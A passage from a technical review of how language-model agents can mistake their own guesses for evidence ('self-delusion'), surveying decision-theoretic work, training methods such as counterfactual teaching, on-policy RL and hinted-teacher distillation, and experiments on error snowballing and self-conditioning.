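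ξ(oₜ | h, aₜ) = Σᵢ wᵢ(h, aₜ) · νᵢ(oₜ | h, aₜ)

where wᵢ(h, aₜ) = wᵢ · νᵢ(h, aₜ) / ξ(h, aₜ)

Here wᵢ is the starting weight of hypothesis i. (The printed formula for the updated weights omits wᵢ, but the mixture requires it.) The term νᵢ(h, aₜ) includes the probability that hypothesis i gave to the agent's own actions, so a hypothesis that gave them high probability gains weight.

An example with two equally weighted hypotheses shows the effect on planning. Under the first, the agent takes action x with probability 0.9 and gets a reward with probability 0.8. Under the second, those probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2. The action doesn't affect the reward under either hypothesis. Yet when the agent considers x, the weight of the first hypothesis rises to 0.9, and the agent predicts a 74% chance of reward. When it considers the alternative, it predicts a 26% chance, so it picks x. Wyeth and Hutter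 describe this as a kind of sequential action-evidential decision theory. It isn't policy-evidential, because the prediction doesn't depend on what the agent intends to do later.

They also mention a variant that removes the action probabilities from each hypothesis before mixing, instead of from the finished mixture. Then only observations change the weights. In the example, both hypotheses keep a weight of 1/2 and the forecast is 50% for either action. This variant intervenes on all the agent's actions, including past ones, so it is the closest match in this theory to what Ortega and colleagues recommend.

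The main negative result concerns a very simple environment, in which the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same digit as its reward. Wyeth and Hutter show that for some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI's mixture never properly learns this rule. The probability it assigns to every reward so far matching its action shrinks towards zero. AIXI's ordinary mixture keeps that probability above a fixed positive level on every sequence of actions, because the copying environment is one of its hypotheses.

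No computer program can generate the sequence of actions that causes this failure. The failure also depends on the fact that the mixture's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. Rescaling them to add up to 1 makes the mixture's probability for the actual next observation tend to 1 in any deterministic environment, for any sequence of actions. A language model's next-token probabilities always add up to 1, so the rescaled mixture is the closer comparison. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether this positive result extends to environments with randomness, but think it unlikely.

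Both theorems allow an adversary to choose the actions, but joint AIXI would choose its own by planning and might never produce a sequence that defeats its predictions. When Wyeth and Hutter wrote in April 2025, it was unknown whether joint AIXI would learn to act well in reasonable environments. The usual proofs of learning don't settle this because they assume that the true process is among the hypotheses. Planning with the mixture is harder to compute than any hypothesis in it, so joint AIXI can't fully predict its own behaviour.

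### Agents that can predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues extend the hypotheses to include the agent, so that each one describes a "universe" made up of the agent and its surroundings. If the mixture gives some weight to the universe the agent actually inhabits, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth, its forecasts of both actions and observations converge to the correct ones with probability 1.

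The condition is hard to meet because it is circular. The agent's policy depends on its mixture, so adding that policy to the hypotheses changes the mixture, which changes the policy again. One solution uses a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about the output of programs, including programs that consult the same device. Meulemans and colleagues also construct an alternative, which they call a reflective universal inductor. Wyeth and Hutter agree that reflective oracles resolve the problems they found in joint AIXI.

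In the long run, a grain of truth would also protect a conditioning agent from the error in the bandit. The agent's forecasts come to match the universe it is actually in, where its pulls reflect no hidden knowledge of the best arm.

Meulemans and colleagues illustrate their action-evidential rule mainly with a prisoner's dilemma between copies. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that knows its opponent is an exact copy can take its own choice as evidence of the copy's choice, and on that basis it should cooperate, whereas a causal agent defects. This case is the exception from the previous section, in which θ concerns the author.

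Two agents can also be linked without being exact copies, for instance because they come from the same base model or arrived separately at the same strategy. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because much of the program can describe both. A mixture that favours short descriptions therefore favours such universes. Meulemans and colleagues prove that this mixture always starts with some statistical link between the agent's policy and its environment, so it initially lacks the independence that would make conditioning harmless.

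### Forecasts for actions the agent almost never takes

The convergence result covers only the histories that the agent actually produces. To plan, an agent also needs forecasts for the actions it rejects.

The five-and-ten problem, from research on embedded agency (the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about), shows how an agent can choose badly when it reasons about its own actions. An agent may take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It knows its own program, and it searches for proofs of what each choice would yield. If it finds a proof that taking the five yields $5 and taking the ten yields $0, it takes the five. But in ordinary logic, "if the agent takes the ten, it gets $0" is true whenever the agent does not take the ten. So if the agent could prove the claim about both choices, the claim would be true. Löb's theorem, a result about formal systems that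 reason about their own proofs, then implies that such a proof exists. If the agent finds that proof first, it takes the five.

Probabilities replace the false proof with an unsupported forecast. The forecast for an action is a ratio,

P(o | a) = P(a, o) / P(a)

and it is undefined if the agent is certain not to take the action. Everitt and colleagues therefore require the model to give every action some probability in every hidden state. Meulemans and colleagues have a similar condition, a "grain of uncertainty", which they can meet by adding one completely random universe to the hypotheses. With these conditions the forecast exists, but nothing makes it accurate.

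Suppose the agent's model assigns a one-in-a-million chance per run to a fault that makes the agent take the ten and also cancels the payment. Without a fault, the agent takes the ten once in a billion runs and keeps the money. Given that the agent takes the ten, a fault is about a thousand times as likely as no fault, so the evidential forecast for the ten is about one cent. The agent therefore takes the five every time and gets no evidence against the forecast. The causal rule leaves the chance of a fault at one in a million and correctly values the ten at almost $10. But it relies on the model's prediction for an agent that takes the ten without a fault, and a learned model would have data on that from only about one run in a billion.

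Training makes forecasts of what follows a rare action unreliable. A predictor's average error on observations weights each error by how often the preceding action occurs, so even a large error after a one-in-a-million action hardly affects the average. A network may still forecast correctly by generalising from similar actions, or from texts in which other people took the same action. But those people had their own reasons for acting, so the confusion about authors can return.

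This is why Meulemans and colleagues qualify their result about groups of their agents. They prove that, given a grain of truth, the agents approach a state in which each agent's policy is nearly the best one according to that agent's own beliefs. Proving that the policies are also best given how the agents are really related requires additional conditions.

### Predictor-policy incoherence

A planner can also be wrong about its own later actions. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence and illustrate it with a card game. A player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Choosing three diamonds guarantees a reward. If the first card is a heart, the player gets the same reward with probability 1/2, whatever comes next. If the first card is a diamond and either later card is a heart, the player gets nothing. The best strategy is to choose three diamonds.

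Now train a model on players who choose at random, and use it to play by asking which card comes next in a game that ends in reward. A random player who opens with a diamond succeeds 1/4 of the time, and one who opens with a heart succeeds 1/2 of the time. So among the successful games

P(diamond | reward) = (1/2 · 1/4) / (1/2 · 1/4 + 1/2 · 1/2) = 1/3

and the model opens with a heart two times out of three. Its data about random players are correct. But after a diamond, this model would always go on to play two more, since no other continuation leads to a reward. It avoids the better opening because the people in its data usually wasted it. In self-delusion, the model treats its action as that of someone who knows a hidden fact. Here it treats its opening move as that of an average player, who will play the rest of the game badly.

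A planner that compares outcomes can make the same error. Meulemans and colleagues describe one that optimises only its next action and uses the joint model to predict its later ones. With a model of random players, it values a diamond at 1/4 and a heart at 1/2. If it optimised all three moves, it would value the diamond at 1. They show that, under additional assumptions, such planners end up planning fully, because the model learns to predict their improved choices.

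Douglas and colleagues propose fixing the model itself by repeatedly retraining it on its own successful games. Applying their definition by hand gives the following figures.

| Policy | Chance of opening with a diamond | Chance of reward |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Model conditioned on reward | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After one round of retraining | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After two rounds | 2/3 | 5/6 |
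| After three rounds | 4/5 | 9/10 |

The model's own diamond openings always succeed and its heart openings succeed half the time, so each round of retraining doubles the odds of a diamond, from 1:2 to 1:1, 2:1 and 4:1. Douglas and colleagues prove that in any finite game of this general type the process converges to an optimal policy, as long as the starting policy gives every action a nonzero probability. An action with probability zero never appears among the successes, so retraining can't bring it back. A very unlikely action can recover, but slowly. If the model initially opened with a diamond once in a million games, it would need about twenty doublings to reach even odds.

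The measure of incoherence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two probability distributions over moves, the model's ordinary one and its distribution given that the game ends in reward. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical, and in theory it should go to zero in the limit.

To test this, they trained a small transformer on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe. They had it play against an opponent that moved at random, and set the model's input to indicate that the model would win. They then retrained it on 10,000 of these games and repeated the step. A win scored 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, and the figures are averages over four repetitions.

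| | Before retraining | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score when moving first | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Score when moving second | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Incoherence when moving first | 4.48 | 4.05 | 4.63 |
| Incoherence when moving second | 6.06 | 5.20 | 5.68 |

Play improved, mostly in the first round of retraining. The measured incoherence fell and then rose again, ending slightly above its starting level when the model moved first. Douglas and colleagues point out that their theory predicts a decline only in the limit, so two rounds do not refute it. But the results give little evidence that the scores rose because incoherence fell. Practice against a particular weak opponent could have improved the scores without changing how well the model anticipates its own moves. The model had moved first in all the retraining games, and without the signal that it would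 win, its score rose from 0.57 to 0.77 when it moved first but did not improve when it moved second.

### Tests on Newcomb-like questions

Researchers have also asked language models about decision theory directly. DTBench, a benchmark from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has 537 multiple-choice questions about problems in which an agent's decision is informative about similar agents. The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of them. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that publishes results on the benchmark, 407 of the questions have objectively correct answers. Random guessing scores 40% on these, and the benchmark's creators think the highest achievable score is at or near 100%, because a second expert checked every answer. The other 130 questions, which don't count towards the score, ask for a model's attitude, such as whether it recommends taking only the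 opaque box in Newcomb's problem. The published data include how often a model's answers match what evidential decision theory recommends.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) measures how similar two agents are by the share of questions of this kind that they answer the same way. Two agents answering at random would agree on about 34% of them. In one sample question, a gene causes heart attacks and also makes people wake up late, and the agent has to say whether waking up late causes heart attacks.

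A model can correctly answer "no" to that question and still make the corresponding mistake in its own forecasts. The question is about people described in the text, and a model can learn the right answer from the many discussions of such puzzles. Whether it makes the mistake depends on how its probabilities change after it samples a token. A model that argues for causal decision theory whenever someone asks could still write a guessed port number into a transcript and then treat the guess as established. A model that endorses the evidential rule could avoid this error if it had learned that its own guesses carry no information about a user's files.

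Neither the answers to attitude questions nor a high score on the questions with correct answers can distinguish these cases. To do that, one would have to let a model guess at a hidden fact and compare the probabilities it gives to that fact just before and just after the guess.

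## How training treats written and read tokens differently

At each stage of training, developers choose which tokens the model has to predict and whose actions it reads while predicting them. Self-delusion, in which a model treats its own guess as evidence, depends mainly on the second choice, because some of the writers whose actions the model reads knew facts that it can't see.

### Pretraining

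In pretraining, the model predicts every token in a very large collection of text, most of it from the web. If a tutorial contains a command followed by its output, the model learns to predict both. The tutorial's author usually knew that the command would work, so the model learns, correctly for this text, to condition on actions and treat a command as good evidence for what it presupposes.

Some web text now comes from language models. Ortega and colleagues argue that if a model's own text enters its training data, relearning from it only confirms the model's delusions. Suppose a model guesses that Maxwell wrote a paper and then adds three paragraphs about Maxwell. A model trained on this text learns again that paragraphs about Maxwell follow his name. The text doesn't depend on who really wrote the paper, so it can't correct the guess.

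### Expert transcripts and the loss mask

Developers next fine-tune the model on a smaller set of chosen examples. For an agent, these can be transcripts of an expert using tools, where the expert is a person or a stronger model. Training reduces a number called the loss:

L = − Σₜ mₜ · log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The loss mask m is 1 for each token the model should learn to write and 0 for the rest, usually everything from users and tools. The code in Wolfe's *Agentic World Models* applies this mask by replacing the targets where m is 0 with −100, a value that the loss function skips.

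When xₜ is tool output, the mask removes it as a target, so the model isn't trained to write it. Every later term still conditions on xₜ and on the expert's earlier actions, so the model reads both while it learns to predict the expert's next action.

Masking the loss on read tokens does not remove self-delusion when a model is trained on expert transcripts. In the five-armed bandit, suppose developers fine-tune a model on records of the erratic expert and mask the loss on the reward tokens. After a failed pull of arm 3, the expert in these records pulls it again 27% of the time. An ideal model learns to do the same with or without the mask, while an intervening agent would pull it again only 14% of the time.

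Masking the expert's earlier actions as well would change nothing, since they would remain in the context. Deleting them from the context would remove the false evidence, but the model couldn't interpret the rewards, because the context would no longer show which arm produced each one.

The damage the transcripts do depends on what the expert knew. A developer working on her own project knows where its files are, while a stronger model that saw only the task description has to guess, though its guesses may draw on more general knowledge than the student has.

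### Reinforcement learning on the model's own actions

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a program scores the attempts. This is called on-policy training because the current model generated the sequences it is trained on. *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical set-up for agents that work in a computer terminal, using a common method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model tries each task sixteen times, and an attempt earns a reward of 1 if the final tests pass and 0 otherwise. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of the sixteen attempts pass, those two each have an advantage of about +2.65 and the others each have about −0.38.

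Leaving out some safeguards against large changes, the loss is

L = − Σₜ A · log p(aₜ | hₜ)

where A is the advantage of the attempt, aₜ is an action token and hₜ is everything before it. Only tokens sampled from the model receive credit or blame. The terminal's output stays in the context but is never a target.

This mask looks like the one for expert transcripts, but here the model wrote the actions itself. In the bandit, it made the first pull without information about which arm was best. Across many attempts that begin with a failed pull of arm 3, a second pull of arm 3 yields a reward 29% of the time, while a pull of each other arm yields one 37% of the time. Training on these rewards shifts probability away from arm 3, as correct beliefs would. In principle, on-policy data removes the effect of self-delusion on the agent's choices, because the actions reflect only information the model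 has.

Training a model to copy all its own actions produces an expected change of zero, because the model already gives those actions the probabilities with which they occur. The correction has to come from something that depends on the hidden fact, such as a reward, an observation or an expert's advice.

Reinforcement learning may also correct the agent's choices without correcting its predictions. Shrivastava and colleagues found that GRPO raised success rates but barely changed how well models predicted terminal output. A model could therefore learn to check a file after guessing its contents, yet still assign too high a probability to the guess.

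### The padlock experiment

Douglas and colleagues corrected the forecast directly in their game with fifteen switches. Each game starts with the switches in random positions, and the player flips one per turn. A success token appears when all fifteen match a code. The experts knew the whole code, but the model could learn only the first ten positions.

For the second round of training, Douglas and colleagues had the model play the game itself, labelled each game a failure if the model had not found the code, and trained the model on the results. They show that this should work because the model chose each action without seeing θ, so it learns the forecast for an intervention, P(o | do(a)), from its own games. A model trained on expert records instead learns the evidential forecast P(o | a), which counts the action as evidence about θ.

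The delusion score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predicted probability of the success token and the correct probability. The score was 1.39 before retraining and 0.18 after. A model would score 1.39 if it assigned probability 1 to an event with a true probability of 1/4.

The success rate stayed at about 16% to 17%, because correcting the forecast does not give the model the last five digits. A player who flips each of the last five switches at most once passes through at most six of their 32 possible settings, so they open the lock in at most 19% of games. Both versions of the model were close to that limit. Douglas and colleagues expected the retrained model to try more combinations, but its success rate is little evidence that it did.

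The expert records were still useful. A model trained only on random play, for the same total number of steps as the other model, opened the lock in 0.05% of games. Douglas and colleagues suggest learning the structure of a task from experts and then removing the delusion, which takes less data.

The proof requires the hidden fact to be drawn afresh, independently of the model's action. Agent training may violate this when it reuses tasks. If a model has memorised which port each training project uses, the port numbers it writes in training are no longer guesses, and it could learn to trust the numbers it writes for projects it has never seen.

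Discarding failed attempts also brings the problem back. *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, a 2025 method, trains agents to predict the results of actions, and *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) describes a version that uses a model's own attempts. For each task, the researchers ran four attempts and drew training examples only from the one with the highest score. In the two-box problem, at least one of four attempts would find the prize 15 times out of 16. The model would therefore learn to expect a prize after about 94% of its choices, although it finds one only half the time.

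### Factual and counterfactual teaching

Ortega and colleagues proposed a way to imitate an expert without inheriting the expert's evidence. The method needs an expert who can see θ and is available during training. Each round has the following steps.

1. The model predicts the expert's next action and samples its own action from that prediction.
2. The expert, who sees θ and the model's history so far, reveals what they would have done. The model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action.
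3. The training program discards the expert's action and carries out the model's.
4. The model predicts the next observation, and the environment supplies the real one as the target.

Ortega and colleagues call the signal from the environment "factual teaching", because the observation really happened, and the signal from the expert "counterfactual teaching", because nobody carries out the expert's action.

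In the bandit, suppose the model pulls arm 3 and gets no reward. The expert then states which arm they would pull. Arm 3 is the best arm in only 8% of games with this history, because the model chose it blindly and it gave no reward. The expert names arm 3 in 0.08 × 0.6 + 0.92 × 0.1, or about 14%, of these games, and the model learns the correct probability.

The general proof works the same way. The probability of reaching a given history contains a factor for each of the model's actions, but none of these factors depends on θ, so they cancel. The loss is therefore smallest when the model's prediction equals the expert's policy averaged over P(θ | do(a), o).

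The table compares what an ideal model would learn from different kinds of training about the pull that follows a failed pull of arm 3.

| Training | Who made the first pull | What determines the second | Chance of pulling arm 3 again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert records, with or without a mask on rewards | The expert | The expert's recorded pull | 0.27 |
| Copying its own actions after learning from expert records | The model | The model's own pull | 0.27 |
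| Counterfactual teaching | The model | The pull an informed expert recommends | 0.14 |
| Reinforcement learning for the next reward | The model | The rewards | 0 |

The method resembles DAgger, a 2011 algorithm in which an expert labels the situations that a student reaches. DAgger addresses a different failure, in which a student's mistakes lead to situations that the expert's records never include, as when a student driver drifts towards the edge of the road. Ortega and colleagues point out that DAgger helps less once a student can predict the expert exactly. Self-delusion persists even then, however much data the student has, because the same history means something different when the student produced it.

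Recorded demonstrations can't replace the live expert. Suppose a record shows the expert opening box 1 and finding the prize, but the model in training samples box 2. The record doesn't show what would happen next. The developer could switch to a record that starts with box 2, but the expert always opens the box with the prize, so the prize would be in box 2 in that record. The model would then find the prize whichever box it chose. More records would have the same problem. Ortega and colleagues concluded in 2021 that learning from records alone requires assumptions about the hidden variable, and they left open how to build these into training.

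### Teachers that see a hint

Asking a human expert about every token would be impractical, but another language model can take the expert's place. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes the text and learns to match the probabilities a teacher model gives for the next token at each point. For this to work as counterfactual teaching, the teacher needs information the student lacks. Several recent methods therefore give the teacher privileged information, which is available only in training. The teacher is often the same network as the student, with a hint added to its prompt.

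*Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) sets out one such method. Let s be the text the student has written so far, z the hint, q the teacher's probabilities and p the student's. The student's loss is

Σₐ q(a | s, z) · [log q(a | s, z) − log p(a | s)]

with a cap on each term. Ignoring the cap, the average loss is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's averaged over the hints that could accompany s. If the hint reveals θ and the teacher acts as the expert would, this is exactly the target of counterfactual teaching.

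*Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) presents a method that combines reward with a penalty in the opposite direction, from student to teacher. This penalty favours actions to which the teacher gives non-negligible probability under every hint. Suppose the two-box problem has a third option, asking where the prize is, and a teacher given the answer assigns probability 0.9 to the right box, 0.01 to the wrong one and 0.09 to asking. A student trained on the first loss would ask 9% of the time, while one trained only on the reverse penalty would ask 32% of the time. The second student would be more cautious than the student in counterfactual teaching, though that may be an advantage.

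The same paper's other method, π-Distill, generates text with the hinted teacher and trains the teacher and student jointly. This is further from counterfactual teaching, because the teacher has seen the hint when it writes the text. As with expert transcripts, the student can learn to treat the teacher's actions as evidence of what the hint contained.

The content of the hint matters too. *PR-OPD* (2026) describes a group of methods in which the hint is a skill that the model won't see once deployed. If a skill applies to every task, the student can learn it, and it isn't a hidden fact about any particular task. If a hint reveals only part of θ, the teacher may itself mistake the student's guess for evidence about the rest. *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (2026) notes that in tasks with many turns, the student can reach situations where the teacher's advice is unreliable.

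Even a perfect version would share a drawback with Ortega and colleagues' method. A teacher that already knows the port is 8080 has no reason to open the configuration file, so a student that imitates the teacher learns to guess the port with well-calibrated probabilities, when it would do better to check the file. Reward can teach the student to check, which gives methods that combine a hinted teacher with reward an advantage over pure imitation.

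### Training on observation tokens

None of these distillation losses trains the model to predict what the environment returns, which is the factual half of Ortega and colleagues' scheme. Other researchers have recently added that half to reinforcement learning, mainly to get more out of failed attempts. In Shrivastava and colleagues' experiments with the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, often fewer than 15% of attempts succeeded. When all the attempts at a task fail, GRPO provides no training signal, but the terminal output still shows how computers respond to commands.

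The ECHO method adds a second loss on the terminal's output tokens, with a weight of 0.05. It needs no additional attempts, and the model has already computed the necessary probabilities. The agent's performance levelled off or fell at a weight of 0.1, and at 0.2 training could collapse into attempts whose output was easy to predict but useless.

*Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests a related method, PaW, on household tasks in a text game (ALFWorld) and on a simulated shop (WebShop). *Model What Matters* (Ran, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies ECHO's loss to questions that the agent answers by searching Wikipedia. The table gives a selection of their success rates in percent.

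| Source | Model and test | GRPO alone | With observation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrivastava and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, TerminalBench-2.0 | 2.70 | 5.17 |
| Shrivastava and colleagues | Qwen3-8B first trained on expert transcripts, TerminalBench-2.0 | 7.64 | 7.87 |
| Shrivastava and colleagues | Qwen3-14B, TerminalBench-2.0 | 5.17 | 10.79 |
| Lu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B, ALFWorld | 70.0 | 77.9 |
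| Lu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, WebShop | 66.5 | 70.5 |
| Ran and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B, multi-step questions | 18.88 | 17.71 |
| Ran and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, multi-step questions | 35.79 | 38.15 |

The gains are usually real but uneven, and the models are small. TerminalBench-2.0 has 89 tasks, and each model tried each task five times, so the first row shows a rise from 12 to 23 successes in 445 attempts, and the second a rise from 34 to 35. The model in the second row had probably already learned from expert transcripts much of what ECHO teaches about terminals.

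Ran and colleagues attribute the drop in the sixth row to irrelevant text in the search results. Their method scores each retrieved sentence by how probable it makes the model's next response, and trains only on those with high scores. It raised the two results for multi-step questions to 22.06% and 40.48%. But this selection has a weakness as a remedy for self-delusion, because a sentence that contradicts the model's guess, and that the model ignores, is likely to score low and be left out of training.

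PaW has a similar weakness. Observations contain random strings and product names that nobody could predict, so Lu and colleagues replaced the usual loss for each token, −log p, with 1 − p, which makes unlikely tokens affect training less. Suppose a deluded model gives the frog a probability of 1% and then finds the frog. The usual loss pushes the model towards the right answer about a hundred times as hard as PaW's does.

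Models can also memorise some observations. According to Wolfe's summary, *True Agents Model the World* applied ECHO to web research and to programming in Forth, a little-used language. In Forth, training on code output alone worked better than training on both the output and the documentation the agent had looked up, but training collapsed after about 500 steps. In web research, the models began to overfit after one pass through the tasks.

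Shrivastava and colleagues also continued training their best 8-billion-parameter model without any reward, using only the prediction of terminal output. Its success rate rose by 3.8 percentage points on new tasks like those from its earlier training. On two less familiar sets it rose by 10.0 and 5.2 points, after the researchers removed attempts with malformed commands. On a fourth set it fell by 3.9 points. They suspect that the terminal output in those tasks contained less information about which action would help. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) makes the general point that the facts needed to choose a good action may be spread over many earlier steps and absent from the next observation.

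ECHO meets the conditions that corrected the forecast in the padlock game, because the model acts, the real environment responds, and the model learns to predict the response. It should therefore reduce self-delusion, but none of these studies measured that. Shrivastava and colleagues found that ECHO cut Qwen3-14B's average error per token of terminal output from 0.24 to 0.07 on familiar tasks, but they measured this on commands written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The result shows that Qwen3-14B learned how terminals respond, but it doesn't show how much the model relies on its own guesses.

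### Stale data, inserted text and other agents

In large training runs, the model often changes between generating an attempt and learning from it. This does little harm for self-delusion about a user's files, because the older version of the model hadn't seen the files either. It matters more for written calculations, where the right update depends on the reliability of the version that wrote them. If the older version got 20% of its multiplications wrong and the current one gets 5% wrong, stale data trains the current model to rely too little on its arithmetic. *ObsSpec* (2026) limits the problem for a separate model that predicts observations by retraining that model on each new batch of attempts as the agent changes.

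On-policy training also does not cover prefills, which are text that developers sometimes insert where the model's own output would go. If a developer who knows the project inserts "The settings are in `prod.toml`", the model should treat it as true. A model that has learned to treat everything in that position as its own guess would give the sentence too little weight, which is the opposite of self-delusion.

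Ortega and colleagues recommend treating a token x and its intervened version do(x) as different symbols. With three tokens that can each be 0 or 1, there are 8 possible histories if authorship doesn't matter and 64 if the model may have either written or read each token. They argue that training has to cover every token in both roles, because nobody knows in advance who will write which part of a conversation.

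Reports from other agents raise the same difficulty, because they reach the model as observations even though the agents may have been guessing. On-policy training can teach a model how reliable its partners were during training. A model whose partners always opened a file before describing it would learn to rely on such descriptions, and would probably still rely on them when a new partner hadn't opened the file.

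## How an agent's earlier output affects its later steps

A model trained on expert records can rely too heavily on its own guesses, and training it on its own actions can reduce this reliance. Researchers have tested trained models by placing errors in the context where the model's own output would normally be, then measuring what the model writes next.

### Snowballing answers

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), an early study of this kind, tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer, such as whether 9677 is prime. Both models nearly always started with "yes" or "no" and then justified the answer. GPT-4 said that 9677 is not prime and supported this with the false equation 13 × 745 = 9677. When asked about such claims in a new conversation, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected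 87%. The models could recognise most of these claims as false, but wrote them anyway once a wrong answer was in the context.

Telling the models to reason first made wrong answers much rarer, though mistakes in the reasoning could also lead to more mistakes. Current models usually reason before they answer, so these percentages are weak evidence about how they perform.

### The running-sum experiment

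*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models carry out steps when the prompt supplies both the knowledge and the plan. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn the user names one word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total and reports the new total. If the total is 57 and the next word is "doubt", worth −64, the right answer is −7. In the main experiments the model had to answer without writing any reasoning.

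All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

Small error rates add up over a long task. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never recovers from a mistake, its chance of completing H steps is p^H. This falls to one half at

H = ln(1/2) / ln(p)

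which is about 69 steps for p = 0.99 and 34 for p = 0.98. In the experiment, however, p itself fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. An early mistake therefore doesn't automatically make later turns wrong.

The decline could come from the growing length of the text or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower than at the start, which is an effect of length. It fell further as the share of errors rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect after an error-free history, but errors in the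 history reduced their accuracy too.

Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning, meaning only that a model makes more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors. Kim and colleagues use the term more broadly in their work on written reasoning.

The difficulty of each step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested the same sizes of Qwen3 on a counter that the model wrote out and raised by 1 at every step. The models kept the counter accurate where they had failed at the running sum. Each step of the running sum requires a lookup and a two-digit addition, and models did each task almost perfectly when Sinha and colleagues tested the two separately.

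### Reasoning and self-checks

Qwen3 models with reasoning enabled did not self-condition: their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to complete the task successfully rather than produce the most likely continuation. Or the models may be protected because the software removes their reasoning from earlier turns, so they reason about each turn afresh. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models did not refer to their earlier answers.

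This last observation is hard to reconcile with the scoring. A model that ignored its earlier totals would have to add up all 100 numbers again. If those totals were wrong, its result would differ from the last reported total plus the new number and be scored as an error. If Sinha and colleagues scored these runs like the others, the models must have used at least the last total.

It matters which explanation is right because a model that avoids old errors by ignoring its earlier output would lose that protection in tasks that require that output. For example, a coding agent needs its earlier output when it returns to a file it edited an hour ago.

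Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Gemma3 models still did worse after histories that contained errors, even when those histories included written reasoning. When the researchers deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, the models stopped reasoning altogether, even though they were still prompted to.

Prompting models at each turn to verify their last total, and to recompute the whole sum if necessary, had mixed results. It helped Gemma3 models at first, but the longer answers filled their context windows sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and often made mistakes in the check.

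### Repeated errors in agents and newer models

Sinha and colleagues read another group's published, annotated records of failed runs to find out whether self-conditioning affects more realistic agents. They looked for agents that kept repeating or building on a mistake, and estimated that this happened in 48% of failures in ALFWorld (household tasks), 33% in WebShop (a simulated shop) and 20% in GAIA (questions for general-purpose assistants). Because these figures come from reading records, not from an experiment, they can't rule out that some agents repeated a mistake because the same weakness produced it each time, regardless of the earlier text.

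*Pigeonholing* (2026) repeated the error test on other tasks and reports that accuracy fell by 10% to 42% after one earlier mistake in the context and by 24% to 62% after five. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, more than 75% of the wrong answers from seven open-weight models repeated an error already in the context. Each question has four options, so with one wrong option in the context, a model choosing at random among the wrong options would repeat it a third of the time. The models also became more confident after seeing an answer, even an incorrect one.

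Changing a model's earlier replies does not always affect its later results. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) altered assistant replies in recorded conversations and found that later results changed even when the history stayed the same length. Most of the degraded conversations it examined were sensitive to these edits, but only at some turns.

### A sentence inserted into the model's reasoning

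The same dependence appears within a single stretch of reasoning. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies the open model gpt-oss-20b in a small grid world, where the agent has to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. At every step it sees the whole grid, reasons, and moves left, right, up or down.

The researchers cut the reasoning off at various points, made the model choose immediately, and recorded the probability of each move. They then added a sentence saying that, on another look at the grid, the correct move was the model's current second choice. The table covers the 201 cases in which the suggested move differed from the model's final move in the original run.

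| Probability of the model's final move before the insertion | Cases in which the inserted move became the first choice |
|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence of similar form changed the first choice in only 9.6% of cases, so most of the effect came from the content. The effect weakened towards the end of the reasoning (a rank correlation of −0.44 with position). The model is usually more certain by then, and certainty was still linked to resistance after the researchers controlled for position, though more weakly.

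The last row of the table roughly shows how much weight the model put on the inserted sentence. In that row, a second choice has a probability of at most 0.05, so its odds against the first choice are 1:19 or worse. For the second choice to overtake the first, the sentence had to multiply those odds by at least 19. The model's forced choices along the way were optimal about 77% of the time. If an author named the best move 77% of the time and otherwise picked evenly among the other three, a sentence from that author would justify a factor of about 10. The comparison is rough, because several moves can be equally good and a model that has just rechecked the grid may be more reliable than usual, but it suggests that gpt-oss-20b gives sentences in its own reasoning more weight than their reliability justifies.

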